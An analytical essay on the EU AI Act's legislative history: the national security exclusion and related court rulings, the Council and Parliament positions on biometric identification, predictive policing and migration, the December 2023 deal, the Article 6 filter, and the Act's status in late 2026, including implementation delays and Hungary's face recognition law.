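Plixavra Vogiatzoglou sets out the relevant judgments in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). In *Commission v Poland* (2020), a case about the relocation of asylum seekers, the court held that governments must interpret security exceptions to EU law strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, from the same year, it held that national security takes an activity outside EU law only if the state acts alone. The case concerned laws that made telecommunications companies retain customer data. Because these laws imposed duties on private companies in a field the EU regulates, EU law applied even though the purpose was national security. In *Privacy International*, decided on the same day, the court applied the same reasoning to a British law under which such companies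 handed data to the intelligence agencies.

The Council's exclusion does not make this distinction between states and private companies. According to Verfassungsblog, governments had already tried in 2021 to put almost the same clause into a planned regulation on electronic privacy, in response to *La Quadrature du Net*. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the clause "arguably" conflicts with the case law.

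The judgments support ECNL's argument that Article 4(2) did not require the ministers to write such a broad exclusion, but it is less clear that the judgments forbade one. The court decided how far existing EU privacy law reached. It did not hold that the EU must regulate every company that serves an intelligence agency, and legislators may regulate less than the treaties permit. ECNL's argument would be stronger against a government that used the exclusion to escape data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as well as the AI Act. EU data protection law still applies where, for example, an internet provider originally collected the data, and the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. These laws protect people from unlawful surveillance but do not replace the AI Act's requirements for testing and documenting the software.

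Neither side can rely on a precise definition of national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the court described it as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, with terrorism as an example. EU law defines public security, which includes ordinary police work, in similar terms. The court separated the two by the seriousness and nature of the threat, which is hard to assess when a company is still designing its product. Article 5 of the Council's text also lists terrorism among the grounds on which police may use live face recognition. If an intelligence service took over a terrorism investigation from the police, its government could argue that neither the article's ban nor its conditions applied.

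ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) also asserts that a blanket exclusion goes against the expectations of EU citizens, citing a poll that ECNL had commissioned. It does not give the poll's sample, question or results. Answers could depend heavily on whether the question mentioned terrorism or the surveillance of protesters, so without these details the poll is weak support for the claim.

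### One product, two buyers

Suppose a company sells the same face-recognition software to a police force and a domestic intelligence service, and both want to use it at a demonstration. The software has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements because the company sells it to the police, so the intelligence service also gets a tested and documented product.

Police could not scan a crowd live to identify peaceful demonstrators, since no exception in Article 5 covers this. They could scan recordings afterwards, with human oversight and logs that a supervisor could inspect. An intelligence service acting for national security could scan the crowd live, and the Act would not require it to obtain a judge's approval or keep logs. A demonstrator could not complain under the Act, though national law and the European Convention on Human Rights might still make the scan illegal.

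If the police then asked the intelligence service to search the crowd for a burglar, the Act would apply because the search would be for law enforcement. The case is harder if the service identifies a demonstrator in its own investigation and later gives the name to the police. The service has used the software only for national security, and the police have not used it at all. Article 2(3) does not address such handovers, so a person could face a criminal investigation because of a scan that the police could not lawfully have made themselves.

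The company could also build a separate version for intelligence services, and that version would not have to meet any of the Act's requirements. According to Verfassungsblog, this would probably not be profitable, because security agencies often depend on commercial products and the company would have to maintain two versions. If so, the exclusion would remove limits on the software's use more than it would lower its quality.

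Hungary is an early test of whether governments will rely on the national security exclusion under the final Act. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that ECNL and two other organisations asked the Commission to act against Hungary over its use of face recognition, which they consider a breach of the Act. Hungary had not invoked national security at that point. The article warns that it easily could, but the case is not yet an example of the abuse the groups predicted.

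### The governments behind the changes

AlgorithmWatch argued that Germany had retreated from its coalition promise, citing unnamed sources who blamed the interior ministry. It also cited a report by the German news service Tagesspiegel Background that Germany had called for looser requirements in policing, migration, asylum and border control. AlgorithmWatch noted that soon afterwards, the Council's draft of 19 October 2022 contained exemptions from transparency in these areas.

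This sequence does not prove that Germany caused the exemptions, because the joint letter of 17 October, which cited an earlier draft, already objected to transparency exemptions for police and migration authorities. Germany may have reinforced or widened a change already under way.

A German position paper, which the civil rights organisation Digitalcourage published in January 2023, helps to explain why heise online could count the German government among the supporters of a general ban. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, an article from the same month, reports that Germany opposed live face recognition by police but wanted them to be able to search existing images with such software. It adds that German police already compare pictures of unknown suspects with a federal database of the faces of 3.6 million people. Biometric Update's *Germany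 positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act biometrics use*, which draws on documents seen by the news site Euractiv, likewise reports that Germany's position was narrower than the total ban it had seemed to support.

Both accounts are therefore partly right. Germany wanted a stricter rule on live recognition by police than the Council adopted. But it wanted a weaker rule on recordings than the coalition treaty had appeared to promise, since the treaty did not distinguish between live and later recognition. Digitalcourage called this a broken promise. The paper also went further than the Council by proposing to rule out the use in criminal proceedings of software that predicts reoffending, and AI scoring of applicants for social housing.

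Germany also wanted a separate law for public authorities' use of AI. Such a law could have been stricter than the Act, but AlgorithmWatch no longer believed that this was the aim, because Germany had asked for looser rules. The other governments did not adopt the idea, so the Act still covered public authorities, with their exemptions.

Evidence about the exclusion of national security points more towards France. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, a report on the ambassadors' agreement of 18 November 2022, attributed the exclusion only to "a number of Member States". Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, published in January 2025, drew on more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings and on interviews with people who had been present.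 It concluded that France had led the effort to loosen the Act for police and border authorities, with support from other governments. It also warned that police could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations if they had national security concerns. The AI Act itself would not stop them, but "freely" overlooks the other laws that still apply.

This is stronger evidence than AlgorithmWatch's unnamed sources because it includes records of what governments told each other. It does not show that France originated the exclusion, which appeared in the Slovenian draft before France took over the presidency in January 2022. But presidencies base their drafts partly on other governments' requests, so the Slovenian text may already have reflected what France and others wanted.

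## The Parliament's 2023 position and what became law

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, six months after the Council, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It voted to ban anyone, including the police, from using live remote biometric identification in public places. Negotiations with the member states' governments began the same evening.

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, had tried to restore exceptions for the police. Its amendments would have let them use live identification to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Members upheld the full ban by 335 votes to 235 (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). They also voted 327 to 233 against a recital in which the EPP argued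 that the technology's benefits, particularly for children's safety, could sometimes outweigh its risks.

The EPP had already lost this argument in committee on 11 May, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, but most of its members still supported the text as a whole. Agreement on live identification was therefore weaker than the final vote suggests, since about two in five of the MEPs who voted on it wanted exceptions.

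### The two positions and the final Act

The table compares the two negotiating positions with the law that resulted, Regulation 2024/1689.

| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for police, with narrower exceptions than the Council's (Article 5(1)(h)) |
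| "Post" identification | High-risk | Banned, except for police searches that a court approves after certain serious crimes | High-risk; police need approval for most searches (Article 26(10)) |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | Banned if based on profiling, personality traits or past offences | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and migration authorities | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f)) |
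| Migration | Several uses high-risk | More uses high-risk; only emotion recognition specifically banned | Several uses high-risk, including identifying people at borders (Annex III, point 7) |
| Registration by users | Public authorities, except police and migration authorities | All public authorities and the largest online platforms | Public authorities; police and migration entries closed to the public (Article 49) |
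| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Nearly all users of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance (Article 27) |
| Complaints and explanations | Any person or organisation may complain; no right to an explanation | Affected people may complain and obtain an explanation | Any person or organisation may complain (Article 85); affected people may obtain an explanation (Article 86) |
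| National security | Excluded | No exclusion added | Excluded if the system is used exclusively for that purpose (Article 2(3)) |

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the official publication of the amendments, shows that the Parliament widened the ban on live identification by deleting the words "for the purpose of law enforcement". The ban would then also have covered shops and football stadiums.

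Under the Parliament's position, a search of recordings needed a court's approval in advance and had to concern a specific serious crime that had already taken place. Ceraulo and Reis presented these two conditions as alternatives, which would have made the rule much looser. The crime had to be on a list in the EU treaties that includes terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime but does not mention murder. Read literally, the text would have stopped police from running face recognition on a railway station's recordings to find a murderer who had acted alone.

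The Parliament also rejected the Council's rule that police could use an unchecked high-risk system in an emergency and seek approval later. It required a court to approve any such use first and removed public security from the permitted reasons.

### Where the Parliament stopped short

The groups largely welcomed the vote. In a reaction published by EUbusiness (2023), EDRi called the Parliament's position "in many ways a win for fundamental rights". Amnesty International UK welcomed the ban on mass surveillance technology but was concerned that the Parliament had left out protections for refugees and migrants.

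On migration, the Parliament added border surveillance and migration forecasting to the high-risk list, as the groups had asked in December 2022. But it did not ban individual risk assessments of migrants or forecasts used to stop people from moving. Its text therefore treated similar software differently depending on who used it. Police could not use a profile to predict whether someone would commit a crime, but a border authority could use AI to assess whether a traveller posed a security risk.

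The text was also inconsistent about lie detectors. It banned systems that infer emotions in border management but kept "polygraphs and similar tools" on the high-risk list for migration authorities, if other laws permitted them. A lie detector that looked for signs of nervousness might have fallen under both rules.

The Parliament also wanted to bring the AI components of the large EU migration databases under the Act after a grace period. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, campaigners asked for a much shorter grace period.

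The Parliament's complaint procedure gave people the right to complain about systems that affected them, and to go to court if the authority ignored the complaint. Unlike the Council's text, it did not give organisations a right to complain on their own account. The Parliament partly made up for this weakness by adding the Act to an EU law that lets approved consumer organisations bring collective court cases.

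### How far the campaign shaped the Parliament's text

The Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, completed a draft report on 20 April 2022. Ministers voted on the general approach more than seven months later, so nothing in the report can be a reaction to that vote.

The European Parliament's draft report contained only one new ban, on predictive policing aimed at individuals or groups. The negotiators justified it by citing the presumption of innocence and the risk of discrimination, as civil society groups also did. The draft also required public authorities to register their use of high-risk AI, required users to tell people when AI helped make decisions about them, and created a right to complain. It kept the Commission's exceptions to the ban on live identification. A ban without those exceptions came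 later, as did bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, most searches of recordings, and the mass collection of facial images from the internet. Computer Weekly reported several of these bans after the committee vote of May 2023.

The draft does not show everything its authors wanted, because they included only the points on which they "could easily agree". EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, published on 21 April 2022, noted that Benifei and many of the other political groups' negotiators already supported a full ban on biometric identification in public spaces. The Parliament as a whole had taken a similar view in a non-binding report adopted in October 2021, before the coalition published its statement that November. According to Computer Weekly, the report opposed police use of AI to predict crime and called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance.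 The civil society groups had already campaigned on these subjects, so they may have influenced that report too, but the order of events does not show that they did.

The case for the groups' influence is stronger on impact assessments and explanations. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint evaluation of the April draft, criticised the absence of both, and both appeared in the June 2023 text. But the evaluation also mentions that members of the Dutch parliament had backed mandatory human rights assessments, so the groups were not alone in asking for them.

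EDRi also claimed to have "successfully pushed" for the duties on users in the draft. The claim is plausible because these duties closely match what the coalition had requested five months earlier. Ceraulo and Reis likewise credited "extensive pressure from civil society" for the longer list of high-risk migration uses, though their own organisation was among those applying the pressure.

The groups partly succeeded on predictive policing. EDRi had warned that the draft would still allow forecasts of crime in particular neighbourhoods. The Parliament later added the words "the person's location" to the ban. These words cover a prediction about someone based on where they live, but probably not a map of likely burglaries made without profiling anyone.

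### The filter in Article 6

The Commission's proposal automatically classified the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, but the Council and the Parliament each added a filter that would exempt some of them from that status.

The Council's filter removed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament instead asked whether a system posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights, based on the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the possible harm. A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and sold it before the three months ended could be fined.

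In the joint statement Access Now published in September 2023, the groups and several consumer organisations rejected both versions. They argued that a company should not be able to "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it, and that authorities lacked the staff to check companies' assessments. They also expected countries to reach different conclusions about the same kind of system, and warned that unscrupulous developers could avoid the law's basic requirements, which would put responsible ones at a disadvantage.

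"Unilaterally" describes the Council's version better than the Parliament's, which let an authority object before the product went on sale. But the Parliament's version treated silence as consent, so an overworked authority could let a dangerous system through by failing to read the notification in time. The groups' point about staffing therefore applied to the Parliament's version as well.

Restoring the Commission's rule, as the groups wanted, would also have imposed the burden of the high-risk requirements even on tools that only reformat job applications.

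The final Article 6(3) combines the two approaches. A listed system escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing a decision, and meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
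- It prepares the ground for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants by their predicted performance therefore cannot use the filter.

The provider still decides whether its system is high-risk, and no longer has to wait for an authority to respond. It must document its reasons and register the system, which gives outsiders a chance to challenge the decision. But police and migration systems are registered in a non-public part of the EU database, so only the authorities can check those entries.

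### The statements during the negotiations

In July 2023, 150 organisations set out their demands to all three institutions in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*. They wanted impact assessments and registration by private as well as public users, a ban without exceptions on biometric identification, and the removal of the Article 6 filter. They also asked the negotiators to reject the exclusion of national security. Several of their demands, including bans on emotion recognition everywhere and on crime forecasts for particular areas, went beyond what the Parliament had adopted.

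In September, alongside the statement on Article 6, EDRi coordinated a second one on policing, migration and national security. Statewatch published it in *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* with 115 signatories, some of them individual academics. An annex went through the negotiating texts article by article. The signatories asked the negotiators to reject the Council's exemptions from registration and from consent to real-world tests, and its recital that border areas are not public spaces. They also asked them to keep the Parliament's ban on exporting systems that are illegal in the EU.

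The signatories argued that discrimination is so ingrained in the data that "all such systems" in policing, security and migration will reinforce it. The concern is reasonable for software trained on arrest records, but the claim is too broad, because a program that checks a passport's security features can be built without data on past policing.

The statement of 29 November addressed only the Council. EDRi and the other signatories urged the governments to "change course" by accepting a full ban on remote biometric identification and giving up "arbitrary exemptions" for police, migration and national security authorities.

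### The deal of December 2023

The final political negotiation began on 6 December 2023 and ended with an agreement late on 8 December. The Parliament gave up its full ban on live identification. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International said the Parliament had given in to pressure from member states and that the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" across the EU.

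Hakobyan was right about the retreat, but the final ban is stricter than the one the governments had wanted. A threat to life must again be imminent, and a threat to critical infrastructure is no longer sufficient reason. Police may search for suspects in 16 kinds of crime instead of 32, and only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Countries can no longer add offences of their own. In urgent cases, police must request authorisation within 24 hours. They still need a national law before they can use live identification.

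In the earlier example of a railway station, police could still scan the crowd for a murderer, but no longer for a man who had burgled houses alone and unarmed. They could search the station's recordings for either man, but would need approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours, except when first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime.

The final law greatly narrowed the other bans in policing and migration. Police may still use software that predicts reoffending if its predictions are based on information such as a person's criminal record, and not only on a profile or personality traits. Police and border guards may also use emotion recognition, subject to the high-risk rules. The final high-risk list omits AI that forecasts migration. AI in the EU's migration databases has until the end of 2030 to comply if it was in place before August 2027.

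The Parliament kept more of its proposals on accountability, though in weaker forms. The final Act includes its impact assessment but requires it of far fewer private users, and omits the six weeks the Parliament had given equality bodies and other representatives of affected people to comment. The Act also omits the Parliament's requirement that users abandon a system if they could not find a way to reduce the risks. It keeps the right to an explanation, but EU or national law may restrict that right, which could matter most in criminal investigations.

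On national security, the governments won the exclusion but had to restore the word "exclusively", which they had removed in 2022.

The Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. The ministers adopted it in May.

### The Act in late 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on interpreting them, which do not bind the courts. Under these guidelines, forecasts of crime in particular places generally fall outside the ban on predictive policing unless they involve profiling individuals. This leaves open the gap that EDRi identified in April 2022.

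Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, because the technical standards companies need were not ready. In 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that the Article 6 filter exempts from high-risk status, but the governments insisted on keeping this duty.

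EDRi and more than a hundred other organisations had opposed the package from the start as a rollback of digital rights. The delay particularly affects policing because the December 2023 deal replaced several of the Parliament's bans with duties for high-risk systems. Until those duties apply, police can use some of the systems the Parliament wanted to ban without following the rules meant to make them acceptable.

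A Hungarian law passed in March 2025 lets police use facial recognition to identify people who attend a banned assembly, such as that year's Budapest Pride march. Attendance is a petty offence punishable by a fine, and is not among the 16 kinds of crime for which the AI Act lets police use live identification. ECNL and two other organisations have therefore asked the Commission to act against Hungary.

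Their case depends largely on when the police identify people. The Commission's guidelines suggest that identification is no longer live once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. If police compared photographs with a database during the march, they could be breaking the ban. Hungary might reply that a petty offence is not a crime, so the police were not engaged in "law enforcement" as the Act defines it.

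If the police waited until the next day to search the recordings, the ban would not apply. Article 26(10) prohibits untargeted searches of recordings that have no link to a crime, but under the new timetable it does not take effect until December 2027. Until then, the marchers' main protection in EU law is the data protection directive for police, which allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary. The Parliament's 2023 text would have banned both the live scan and the later search.
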